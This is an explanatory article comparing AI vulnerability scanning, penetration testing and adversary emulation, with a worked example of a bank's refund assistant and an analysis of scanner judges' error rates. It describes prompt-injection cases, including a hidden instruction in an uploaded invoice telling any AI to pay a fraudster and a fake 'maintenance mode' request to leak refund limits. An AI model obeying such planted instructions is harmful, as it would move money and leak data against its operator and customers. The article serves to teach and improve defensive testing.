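# Telling adversary emulation from checklist scanning in commercial AI red-team services

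## What scans, penetration tests and adversary emulation are

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before a hostile person does. Many companies sell it, but the term covers at least two different services. In one, the provider connects a program to the customer's chatbot, sends it a prepared set of hostile prompts, uses software to score the answers, and reports the results as percentages. In the other, a team works out which attacker the customer has most reason to fear, what that attacker wants, and how such attackers usually operate, then spends days or weeks trying to achieve the same goal with the same methods.

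*AI security testing*, a public guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security community OWASP, uses "AI red teaming" for two different activities. The first is an automated test in which testers collect known attack inputs, pair each with a detection method such as a search pattern, run the set several times and review the hits. The second is an exercise in which testers choose an adversary's objective, such as stealing data, and pursue it over many sessions and along different attack paths. Providers can therefore cite a reputable source for calling either one red teaming, and a buyer can infer little from the term in a contract about which one it covers.

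### What an AI system is and how people attack it

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a customer's file or move money. A company's customers use an AI system, which consists of the model, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the documents the model can search, any memory of past conversations, the tools it can use and the permissions that limit those tools. A tool here is ordinary software that the model triggers by writing a request in an agreed format.

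Suppose a bank has a support assistant on its website. Customers type questions and upload files such as receipts and invoices. The assistant reads the uploads, searches the bank's internal documents for the relevant policy, and can issue refunds through a tool. A failure could therefore lose the bank money as well as embarrass it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on forging a payslip. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions meant to override the company's. A customer might tell the bank's assistant that it is in maintenance mode and should reveal the internal refund limits. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read. A fraudster might email a customer a fake invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for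 any AI that reads the file to pay a refund into the fraudster's account. The customer uploads the invoice in good faith. The model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the hidden instruction as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to obey. Whether any money moves depends on the rest of the system. If the refund tool can pay only the card the customer used for the purchase, the fraud fails even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

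Practitioners do not strictly distinguish these terms. OWASP AI Exchange, for example, lists jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt-injection test. The route an attack takes matters more to a buyer than its label. A tester who only types into the chat box never tests the upload route. Testing that route may require a dedicated interface that sends attack inputs along the same path as untrusted files, through the same filters. It also matters where the tester looks for damage. An unwanted refund appears in the payment records but may not appear in the assistant's reply, so the same guide recommends monitoring downstream systems for such effects.

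### Scan, penetration test, red team, adversary emulation

Security testers had names for different depths of testing long before chatbots. A vulnerability scan is an automated check of a system against a list of known weaknesses. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope and show how far they lead. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the security rules for businesses that handle payment cards. Its short guide for merchants, *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), compares scanning to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and penetration testing to trying to pick the lock.

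PCI SSC's fuller comparison of scans and penetration tests dates back to its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015). The guidance describes a scan as a way to identify, rank and report weaknesses. A scan relies on automated tools, with a person checking the issues they raise, and typically takes "several seconds to several minutes per scanned host" (a host is one computer on the network). A penetration test looks for ways to use weaknesses to defeat a system's security. It is a manual process that may involve tools, and it can last days or weeks, or longer if the work uncovers more to test. A scan report lists potential risks with standard severity scores, whereas a penetration test report describes each weakness, how an attacker could exploit it and to what extent.

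The Council kept those durations when it revised the document as PCI SSC's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017), but it changed the timing of scans from at least quarterly "or" after significant changes to at least quarterly "and" after them. The current card standard, version 4.0.1 (PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 2024), still refers readers to that guidance. The Council posted a request for comments on version 4.0.1 on its blog in June 2026, a few weeks before Malone's *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026), so the standard's wording may change.

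The 2024 standard states, "Scanning for vulnerabilities alone is not a penetration test". PCI SSC also considers it insufficient to try to exploit only the weaknesses that a scan found. A penetration tester will often chain several weaknesses, for example by breaking into one application server and using it as the base for the next attack. At the invented bank, a tester might first get the assistant to reveal the internal document that sets out when the assistant may refund without proof of purchase, then write an upload that fits the exception and check whether the refund goes through. A scan that scored each prompt separately would record at most a minor leak.

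The figures per host do not apply directly to AI. An AI scan is an automated run of prepared or generated attack inputs against an AI system, scored by software. Its running time depends on how many inputs the provider sends and how fast the system answers, so a run of prompts that lasts all weekend is still a scan. The Council's description of an ordinary scan includes a person who verifies the findings, so an AI scan whose results nobody checks does not meet even that description.

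A red team pursues an attacker's objective against an organisation, often without telling the defenders. *Attack Simulation and Penetration Testing*, a datasheet from the British standards and testing company BSI, calls this "attack simulation" and contrasts it with penetration testing. A penetration test covers a known set of assets, and staff often know about it and ignore the alerts it triggers. An attack simulation covers the whole organisation, including its people, processes and technology, and it also measures how the defenders respond, because nobody has warned them. BSI advertises both services and so has a commercial reason to recommend them, but the distinction doesn't depend on that. At the bank, a red team trying to obtain refund money could use the assistant, or phone the support desk and persuade an employee to approve the payment.

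Adversary emulation is red teaming that follows the goals, resources and known methods of a particular attacker or type of attacker. When a financial regulator's scheme governs such work on live systems, it is called threat-led penetration testing. The research organisation MITRE instead treats emulation and red teaming as separate activities. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines adversary emulation as testing that applies intelligence about specific adversaries, and red teaming as an exercise with an adversarial mindset but without known threat intelligence. BSI combines the two in its attack simulations, which pursue agreed objectives by copying the methods of the most likely threats. Treating emulation as the stricter kind of red teaming fits BSI's usage and keeps MITRE's requirement for evidence about a real attacker.

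The first two columns below follow PCI SSC. The red-team and emulation columns draw on BSI and on Strom and colleagues, and their entries on output and clean results follow from the definitions.

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red team | Adversary emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and rank known weaknesses | Show how far an attacker could get within the agreed scope | Reach an attacker's objective and see whether the defenders notice | Check the defences against the behaviour of a particular attacker |
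| Method | Automated tools, with a person checking what they flag | Mostly manual, often chaining weaknesses | Any route the rules allow, through people and processes as well as technology | Routes and methods taken from intelligence on that attacker |
| Duration | Seconds to minutes per host | Days or weeks | Generally longer than a penetration test | Generally longer than a penetration test |
| Output | Ranked list of potential risks | Account of each weakness and how to exploit it | Account of the path taken and of the defenders' response | Record of which of the attacker's methods the defences stopped or detected |
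| Clean result | No listed weakness of medium or high rank turned up | Weak evidence of security | The team missed its objective in the time and under the rules | The defences stopped or detected that attacker's known methods |

Buyers most easily go wrong on the last row. Under the card rules, a scan passes if its report contains no weakness ranked medium or high, as PCI SSC explains. A penetration test has no pass mark, and PCI SSC regards one that found nothing as typically a sign of the tester's shortcomings, not of the target's security. That presumption can be wrong, because a small system retested soon after repairs may have little left to find. Still, a tester who reports no findings should be able to show what they tried.

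A single blocked attack proves little about an AI system, because a model can refuse an input once and comply with it on the next attempt. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. If an AI scan of the bank's assistant records no successes, the bank knows that those inputs failed, over that number of tries, against that configuration. If a team imitating a refund fraudster fails, the bank learns something about the risk from refund fraudsters with that much time and skill, but not much about the risk from a disgruntled employee.

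### Two catalogues of attacker methods

Imitating an attacker requires facts about attackers, and the best-known public source is MITRE's ATT&CK. It sorts what intruders do into tactics (short-term goals during an attack) and techniques (the means of reaching them), and lists which techniques known groups have used. Strom and colleagues trace it to emulation exercises on MITRE's own network, where both the attacking and defending teams used it. MITRE released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques. The October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, along with profiles of 178 groups.

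MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists roughly 101 techniques under 16 tactics in the May 2026 release. MITRE (2023) drew the entries from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. One real attack, on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, cost the authority over $77 million. Other techniques may be in ATLAS because a researcher showed that they work, although no criminal is yet known to have used them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a newer filter that lets users separate mature threats from emerging ones. The same project produced initial scripts for emulating prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

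Strom and colleagues write that the ATT&CK catalogue "is not intended to provide a checklist" and that covering every technique is unrealistic, partly because one technique can take many forms. For example, an intruder can look up a computer's network settings with different standard Windows commands, and a defender who watches for only one will miss the others. This applies at least as much to prompts, which an attacker can reword without limit. A list of stock prompts therefore remains a checklist even if a provider tags each one with the name of an ATLAS technique.

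MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* arranges the documented methods of one group, APT3, in phases and leaves the people who carry out the plan some latitude in how they perform each step. Even a careful emulation is partly a reconstruction, because public reports describe attackers' malware in detail but seldom describe how attackers link one technique to the next. MITRE's team filled in the sequence from general red-teaming experience.

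### The two meanings of "AI pentest"

"AI pentest" can mean either a penetration test of an AI system or the use of AI to penetration-test any system. The bank might order an "AI pentest" to find out whether a stranger can trick its assistant into paying refunds, but receive a test of its website by an AI agent that never interacted with the assistant.

CREST, a body that accredits security-testing companies, distinguishes testing of AI systems from AI-enabled testing, which uses AI to do the testing. When Simpson (2026) announced CREST's requirements for AI-enabled penetration testing in July 2026, she said that a separate accreditation for the security testing of AI was still to come. She also reported CREST research in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI. The label "AI-enabled" therefore applies to most providers, and a buyer can't tell from it what kind of system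 is being tested. A single job can be both, as when an AI agent attacks the bank's assistant.

The older definitions also fit AI-enabled testing poorly. PCI SSC calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" and assumes a competent human attacker, but AI agents can now adapt to a target's responses and build one step on another. It seems more sensible to classify a test by what the tester did than by whether the tester was a person. Running a fixed list of prompts is still a scan, even if an advanced model wrote them. An agent that works its way from a leaked policy document to a completed refund has carried out a penetration test in every respect that matters to the bank, although a card-payment assessor who reads the standard literally might not accept it.

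### Between the scan and the full emulation

Many honest products fall between a stock list of prompts and a full imitation of an attacker. A provider can tailor the list to the customer. OWASP AI Exchange's guide includes this step in its automated procedure, gives the example of getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote prices, and describes the tailoring as creative work that requires an understanding of the system. Emulations also vary in scope. The *Adversary Emulation Library*, a public collection of ready-made plans, contains full plans that run from the first entry to the attacker's objective, and "micro" plans that cover a few linked behaviours common to several attackers. The bank may well learn more from a carefully tailored scan than from a perfunctory penetration test.

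Scanning is a legitimate product. The card rules require scans at least every three months and penetration tests at least once a year, and *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Young's presentation for the Council, describes penetration testing as a complement to scans, not a replacement. The bank would do well to scan its assistant whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool, because a scan is quick and repeats the same checks each time, and hardly anyone could pay for weeks of emulation after every update. The problem is providers selling scans under another name, which buyers of ordinary penetration tests had reason to complain about well before AI.

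## How penetration testing came to be confused with scanning

A company that pays for a penetration test gets a report that lists only the weaknesses the tester found, so a short report may mean that the system is sound or that the tester did very little. Strahan (2020), in *How do you know if you've had a good pentest?*, a post for the testing firm Volkis, admits that buyers have no good way to tell whether a test found everything.

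A year without a break-in does not show that the test helped, because it may be that nobody tried to break in. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) compares security products to a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries, and hiring a burglar to test it would show only what that burglar can do. The tester, however, knows whether the work took two weeks or an afternoon with a scanner.

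### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In a version with dollar figures, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to find a buyer, but because buyers cannot tell one car from another, all cars sell at the same price.

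At $1,000, only people whose cars are worth $1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw. The average drops to $375, and a buyer would now pay only about $560. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth p/2 on average to their owners and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p, so no car sells.

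This happens only if owners know more about their cars than buyers do. If both knew equally little, owners would value each car at the average of $1,000, buyers would value it at $1,500, and the cars would sell.

Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, not for realism, and actual markets seldom vanish. But the pressure he described on better sellers also applies to security testing. Suppose a careful two-week test costs a provider $30,000 to carry out, a scan with a handsome report costs $3,000, and buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $15,000 for either. The careful provider loses money on every job. Unlike a good car, whose quality is fixed, a testing firm can lower its quality to suit the market by spending less time on each customer, while keeping the same name and staff.

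In *A Security Market for Lemons*, Schneier (2007) applied the argument to security products. He begins with the Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said it erased itself after several wrong passwords. The technology site Tweakers.net found that it erased nothing, did not encrypt the data, and had a password check anyone could bypass. Although Schneier is a security specialist, he could not tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better, because the makers of such sticks cite the same encryption methods and make the same claims.

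A secure stick takes longer to design and test, and it usually does less. The insecure one reaches the shops sooner, at a lower price and with more features, and buyers who can't compare security compare price and features instead, so makers who invest in security lose sales. Schneier thinks the same thing happened to firewalls in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when more than a hundred products competed and the ones that were easy to set up won.

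Buyers in such a market need what economists call a signal, a visible mark that lets them tell good from bad. Schneier considers warranties, independent experts, reviews, reputation and official standards, and finds that security buyers mostly have to make do with mediocre signals. Reviewers of intrusion-detection systems, which watch a network for attacks, compared how many attack signatures each product contained because they could count them. An AI scan provider that advertises thousands of prompts offers the same sort of number.

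Haroon Meer, a penetration tester, criticized his own trade in a conference talk, Thinkst's *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012). He complained about competent work, leaving aside useless testers and absurdly narrow scopes. One team might break in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, another through a database attack and reused passwords, and a third with a targeted phishing email. Each would write a valid report that missed the routes the others took. He said testers had begun emulating one another instead of attackers. Their reports still focused on server scans and hardly mentioned web browsers, which he considered the most vulnerable software in use.

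Not everyone in security accepted the comparison with cars. The mailing-list post *interesting paper on the economics of security* (Leichter, 2007) quotes another contributor's objection that every used car is unique and security products are not. One honest laboratory could therefore test one copy of a memory stick and tell everyone the result, and the same would be true of an AI scanner sold in identical copies. But such a test would not help someone buying two weeks of a particular team's time on a system that nobody else owns.

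Grigg objects more fundamentally that sellers of security, like buyers, do not know whether their goods work. If so, the market should not unravel in the way Akerlof described. Grigg instead expects buyers to herd towards whatever passes for best practice. He may well be right that sellers do not know whether a test makes a customer safer, since nobody can observe that directly. But a provider does know whether it ran a scan or a penetration test, and that is enough to support a complaint about mislabelling.

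### What British testers and their clients reported

*The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), a British interview study, provides the fullest evidence on how this worked in practice. It draws on 46 interviews with 54 people. Thirty-two worked for 22 providers, nearly all in the UK, and 15 were clients from 12 organisations. Nine spoke for bodies that set requirements for the industry, such as CREST, and two of them also counted as providers. Lancaster University carried out the study with BSI, which publishes standards and so had some interest in a finding that the industry needed them.

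Providers' main complaint was that competitors sold vulnerability assessments, roughly scans with some manual checking, "badged as penetration tests". The phrase comes from the first version of the study, a 2015 white paper for BSI called *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, which also describes "up-branding" as "widespread". Providers are biased witnesses against their competitors, and the researchers did not count how often this happened. But clients had seen something similar. One said the reports were "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format", referring to a well-known vulnerability scanner.

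Some of the confusion was honest, because providers disagreed about what a penetration test was. Several exploited weaknesses only if the client asked. Otherwise, they checked that a weakness was real and reasoned about what an attacker could do with it, in one case "on the balance of probability". One provider said most of its clients disliked exploitation. Others blamed short contracts, which left no time to check that an exploit was safe to use.

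Clients struggled to tell providers apart, even some that were officially accredited. One said it almost took an expert to hire an expert. Providers said that clients chose mainly on price, and that some wanted only "a tick in the box" and resented any findings. Several clients under CHECK, the government scheme for testing public bodies, believed their peers deliberately narrowed the scope of tests, because the scheme punished them for whatever the tests found.

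Small clients thought most highly of the reports they received. Larger clients, which usually had stronger technical staff, saw more variation in quality. This fits the lemons argument if the least expert buyers are the least able to spot poor work, although small clients may simply have seen fewer reports.

Only seven of the 32 providers said that their reports included any root-cause analysis, and only nine included proofs of concept, such as a command that the client could run to reproduce the problem. One provider called leaving out such material a "business decision". A client who can reproduce an attack can check the repair without paying for a retest.

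Knowles and colleagues concluded that the market failed mainly in scoping and reporting, and that the technical bodies had done well at setting standards for individual testers' skills. This conclusion is less informative about test method than it seems, because the researchers knew that providers were hostile to any standard for the testing itself and deliberately designed the study around other matters. Not everything they heard about method was reassuring. One provider, asked which methodology it followed, answered "whatever's available".

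They recommended agreed definitions and a minimum level of service for each type of test. They also proposed guidelines for reports and for auditors who accept a penetration test as evidence under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. They left client education, ethics, scoring and methods for specialised systems to the industry. They warned that standards achieve nothing without enforcement, which was inconsistent. The government agency CESG reviewed reports written under CHECK, but CREST did not audit its members' reports. Participants at a BSI workshop in July 2015 said a national standard would need the explicit support of both bodies.

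The complaints have continued since. A buyer's guide from the security newsletter tl;dr sec quotes one survey respondent who still saw "too little reliable information" about the services on offer. More than 100 security professionals took part in that survey, according to the guide's bibliography, ramimac.me's *Buying Security* (2022). In *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, Bos (2025) says some firms run a few automated scans, fill in a template and call the result a penetration test. Bos writes for TrustedSec, which competes with those firms.

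### Scanners marketed as penetration testers

Toolmakers contributed to the confusion. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) examined web vulnerability scanners, which explore a website and try attacks on the pages they reach. Vendors often marketed these scanners as "point-and-click pentesting" tools that needed little or no human help. The researchers ran eleven of them, both commercial and open-source, against WackoPicko, a realistic web application that they had filled with known flaws.

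A scanner can miss a flaw because it never reaches the vulnerable page, which may sit behind a form or a script, or because it reaches the page but does not detect the flaw. Doupé and colleagues found that reaching pages was as hard and as important as detecting flaws, and that the scanners missed whole classes of flaw, including flaws in the application's logic. WackoPicko, the study's test application, let a customer apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. Each request looked normal, and the scanners had no representation of what a coupon was for. A refund assistant that pays the same claim twice has a similar flaw.

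Acunetix still advertises that its scanner came first in the study. A buyer learns from this that the scanner beat ten others, but not how much all eleven missed.

Khalil (2018) returned to open-source scanners eight years later in a master's thesis, *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*. The title suggests Khalil thought little had changed. Both tests are now old, and neither covers today's AI agents, which can read a checkout page and work out what a coupon does.

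### Why a buyer may want only a scan

A scanner can still be worth buying. In *State of the Art*, a slide presentation on web scanners, Bau writes that automated testing may cost less and interrupt work less, and that the payment card industry accepts it as a way to comply with its rules. A company can also compare scans from month to month, and a scan catches common mistakes that don't require a skilled tester. A small shop that needs to satisfy a card company may not need anything more.

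The lemons argument applies when buyers would pay for quality if they could see it, so it does not fit a buyer who wants a certificate at the lowest price. That buyer gets what it wants when a provider sells a scan as a penetration test. The harm falls on outsiders who rely on the label, such as the buyer's customers or a regulator. Giving buyers better information would not help these outsiders much.

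### The same conditions in AI red teaming

The AI market has most of the features that caused trouble in ordinary penetration testing. Terms are loosely defined, buyers see only the attacks that worked, and skill is harder to measure than the number of prompts. Even a diligent tester can miss a flaw by chance, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Nobody appears to have counted how many contracts for AI red teaming deliver only a scan, so the claim that the same confusion is happening again is only an inference from similar conditions, though a reasonable one.

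*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 people in China who carried out AI red teaming or worked closely with it. Two worked for outside testing companies. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

The other had tested weather-prediction software. His team got into the system behind it, paused the sensors and generated false disaster reports. The leadership at first thought the reports might make good publicity, but then grew furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness lay in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it. In this case the leadership could tell that the work was good but did not want it.

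Other interviewees described manual checklists. At a social media company, four team members divided up a list of keywords to watch for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them, which is close to scanning by hand. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

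Some evidence pointed the other way. The manager of the expert who had the keyword list told the team to use their imaginations and avoid attacks that anyone could look up. Ren and colleagues worry about that instruction too, because a documented attack may still work. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or a poor fit for their needs.

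The study is small, and more than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals and excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users. Accounts from two outsourced testers are enough to show that customers and managers sometimes press for a lenient result, but not how often this happens, in China or anywhere else.

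### Who owns the testers

Companies that sell AI models or security products have bought some of the companies that make tests for AI systems. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for running attack inputs against AI systems. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Both start-ups sold tests for AI systems alongside filters meant to block attacks. The conflicts of interest described below follow from what each owner sells, and are not evidence that any of these companies has distorted a result.

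A model developer that owns a testing tool has a stake in how its own and its rivals' models score on it. It could favour attacks that its own models resist. It could also train its models on the tool's attack inputs, which would raise their scores more than their resistance to other attacks. Promptfoo's code is public, so outsiders can check it for favouritism, but any developer can also train against the attacks it contains. A bank may also hesitate to let OpenAI's software record where its assistant fails if that assistant runs on a competitor's model.

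A company that sells filters has different incentives. Before the sale, alarming results help it, because many successful attacks give the customer a reason to buy protection. After the sale, it benefits from a clean retest, because continued failures would make the filter look poor. If the same team writes both the attacks and the filter's rules, the filter may block little beyond the attacks used in the test, but the customer would still see a large improvement in the retest results.

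A testing firm that sells neither models nor filters avoids both conflicts, but the customer whose system it criticises decides whether to hire it again.

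## How an automated AI scan works

AI scans follow much the same steps, whichever vendor sells them. Software connects to a target, sends it attack inputs, passes each reply to a judge that classifies the attack as a success or failure, and compiles the results into a report. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found this design in all four tools they compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*.

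Three free tools with public documentation show how much scanners can differ within that outline: garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns. A company that buys a commercial scan may be paying for one of them without knowing it. Many companies have built products on garak, according to its website.

### What the scanner connects to

garak can attack anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools around it. Promptfoo can send messages to an application's web interface or operate the application through a browser, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. A user who has no live application to test can instead enter a prompt and the name of a model, an option described in Promptfoo's *Getting started*.

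At the bank, that shortcut would mean copying the assistant's instructions and sending them to the same model along with each attack. The scan would not test the refund tool, the document search or the upload page, though its report might still name the assistant as the system tested. Some commercial products work at this level by design. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes testing either a bare model or a model combined with guardrails, which are filters on its inputs and outputs. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, one of PyRIT's developers recommends testing through the same screens that customers use. Otherwise a tester can attack the wrong version of the model or miss faults in the software that connects the parts.

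Even a scan of the whole application tests only what the provider sets up. For example, a scanner with a single login cannot show whether one customer can reach another's account. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* lists tests for this, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains how to repeat a set of attacks as different kinds of user, but someone has to create the test accounts.

Tests with planted documents also need preparation. PyRIT can treat a storage account as a target, so a tester can place a file there and then prompt an assistant that reads it. Promptfoo has tests for poisoned document collections. The tester must put the file where an outsider could put it. If the provider puts a false policy in the bank's internal library, the test shows what a disgruntled employee could do, but not whether a customer's invoice could do the same.

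Testing memory takes more than one conversation. An attacker might get the assistant to store a false fact on Monday and exploit it on Thursday, and a scan that starts afresh with every attempt would miss this. Promptfoo includes tests for false memories and for leaks between unrelated sessions.

The scanner judges only the assistant's replies, so its verdicts also don't show whether the bank's fraud team detected or responded to the attacks. The bank could compare its own alerts with the times of the attacks, but a thousand hostile messages in an afternoon are much easier to notice than six from a fraudster.

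### Choosing, varying and sending the attacks

The table compares the three tools as their current documentation describes them.

| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | More than 190 probes, some fixed and some adaptive | A library of prompts and templates, plus attack methods from published research | Mainly a language model, which writes five tests per type of weakness by default |
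| Variation | Encoding, paraphrase or translation | Converters that users can stack, for example to rephrase a prompt or put it in a Word file | Encodings, known jailbreak templates and multi-turn conversations |
| Repetition | Five replies per prompt by default | Single messages, or conversations that pursue a goal | Some attacks go through rewrites until one works or the tool reaches a limit |
| Judge | Mostly word and pattern rules | Yes/no, rating-scale or custom scorers | A language model, GPT-5 by default |

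Fixed prompts are cheap and easy to repeat, but they contain nothing about the bank. Promptfoo asks the user to describe the application's purpose and writes attacks to suit it. Users can also add their own rules, and one of Promptfoo's examples forbids refunds outside the return window without a manager's approval. Such rules are close to what the bank cares about. Generating the tests usually takes about five minutes, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. A provider that advertises attacks "customised to your application" may therefore have written only a one-paragraph description of it.

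If an attack works on one reply in five, its ordinary success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. garak's *Reporting* therefore describes a second measure, the share of prompts that worked at least once in a given number of tries.

In a multi-turn attack, the software uses each reply to write the next message. Promptfoo gives the attacking model the record of earlier attempts. In PyRIT, the judge also determines whether the conversation continues, so a mistake by the judge changes the test as well as the score. If it wrongly marks the attack as successful at the second message, the attack stops before achieving anything.

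### How judges decide and how they fail

A rule-based judge looks for words or patterns, such as a refusal phrase or a marker that the attack tries to make the model print. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it can't take meaning into account. A language-model judge reads the attack and the reply and applies written criteria. It handles unexpected wording better, as long as the criteria fit the case.

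Brokman and colleagues give examples of successful attacks missed by rules and by a language-model judge. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule required a colon after a marker and missed a reply without one. A language-model judge identified harmful advice in half of a two-part answer, but passed the answer because the other half was a refusal.

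Judges also raise false alarms. In another of the examples, a language model wrote the target's requirements, one of which was a way for users to report problems. The judge then failed a good refusal because it didn't include one. At the bank, a judge that isn't told which refund rules are public may report a leak whenever the assistant quotes the website.

According to Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, false positives and false negatives typically arise when the judge has too little information about the application. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* names an incomplete description of the application as the leading cause of false positives. A buyer can ask to see the description the provider gave the judge, which is often short enough to check in a few minutes.

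Settings affect the score too. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the tool counts a judge's score of 0.5 or higher as a successful attack by default, but users can change that threshold. If the judge gives graded scores, a higher threshold can produce fewer successes from the same replies. In Promptfoo, one setting chooses both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the replies, so a provider that switches to a cheaper model may change the result through both the attacks and the grading.

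### How often judges are wrong

The 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues tested the scanners garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models. The researchers labelled more than a thousand replies by hand. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was garak's, at 37%. PyRIT's language-model judges were the most reliable. Developers have changed the tools considerably since then, so these figures are out of date.

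Some of the same researchers, at Fujitsu, studied garak again two years later. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies from three models and scored each reply twice, first with garak's default judges and then with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories.

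To find out which was right, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, independently judge the replies in those 22 categories. On average, the default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. On probes that ask for malicious software, agreement was 21% for the default judges and 95% for Grok-4.1, but on one group of data-leakage probes the default judges did better, with 88% against 79%. Replacing every default judge with Grok-4.1 gave slightly worse results than replacing only 17 of them.

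These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies, but the only human checking was the paper's first author. The study also used garak 0.13.2, and the current version is 0.18.0. The study still shows that a provider can change a customer's score substantially by changing the judge, without any change to the customer's system.

A judge that works well on one set of attacks may do badly on another. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested nine models with 25 conversations in which the attacker pretends to want help preventing a crime. They ran the conversations once from fixed templates and once with a small model that adjusted each message to the target's last reply. A language-model judge scored both runs, and the researchers checked all 450 verdicts by hand.

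| | Adjusted messages | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Attacks that really worked | 108 | 19 |
| Attempts the judge flagged | 113 | 60 |
| False alarms among the flags | 12 | 44 |
| Real successes the judge missed | 7 | 3 |
| Judge's accuracy | 92% | 79% |

With fixed templates, almost three-quarters of the flags were wrong. One reason is that the conversations drifted off course, and the researchers had designed the judge for the other version. The other is that few attacks worked, so there were many harmless replies to flag by mistake and few real successes to flag correctly. Even if the judge had wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless replies, as in the first run, it would have raised about 21 false alarms in the second, more than the 19 attacks that worked. A scan's flags therefore most need checking when the system is well defended.

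Garak's developers measure the accuracy of its judges against labelled replies, but garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that they have not evaluated every judge. If a judge has no accuracy figures, garak calculates the margin of error in its report as though the judge were perfect.

### A thousand attempts on the bank's assistant

Suppose a provider scans the bank's assistant with 50 templates, makes 20 variants of each, and sends every variant once. The judge flags 40 of the 1,000 attempts, and the report gives an attack success rate of 4%.

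About 36 of the 40 flags would be real if they were right as often as in AVISE's run with adjusted messages, but only about 11 would be if they were right as often as in the run with fixed templates. The report would give 4% either way, so a person has to go through the record. The counts that follow are invented to show how the total can change.

The checker first makes sure the attempts reached the assistant. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* separates errors, where the tool could not read the output, from passes and fails, but a home-made script may not. If the bank's website blocked the last 150 messages for arriving too fast, only the other 850 count as attempts, and the blocked messages are not evidence that the assistant resisted.

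Next, the checker reads all 40 flagged conversations against the bank's refund policy. In 15, the assistant refused but repeated some of the attacker's words, which misled the judge. In another eight, it quoted refund rules that the bank publishes. Setting these 23 aside leaves 17 flagged conversations.

For each of those 17, the checker asks for the same thing without the attack. Suppose the assistant gives the same answer in five cases. The bank still has a problem in those five, but no attack was needed to cause it, and the fix is probably to correct the assistant's instructions or its access to documents. garak's developers are building this comparison into the tool, although garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* calls the feature experimental and incomplete as of July 2026.

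The checker then compares all 1,000 attempts with the test system's payment records, which show three refunds. Two match flagged conversations, but the third came from an attempt that rereading the flagged replies would not have uncovered. The judge had passed it because the assistant apologised and said it could not help, although the refund tool had already paid.

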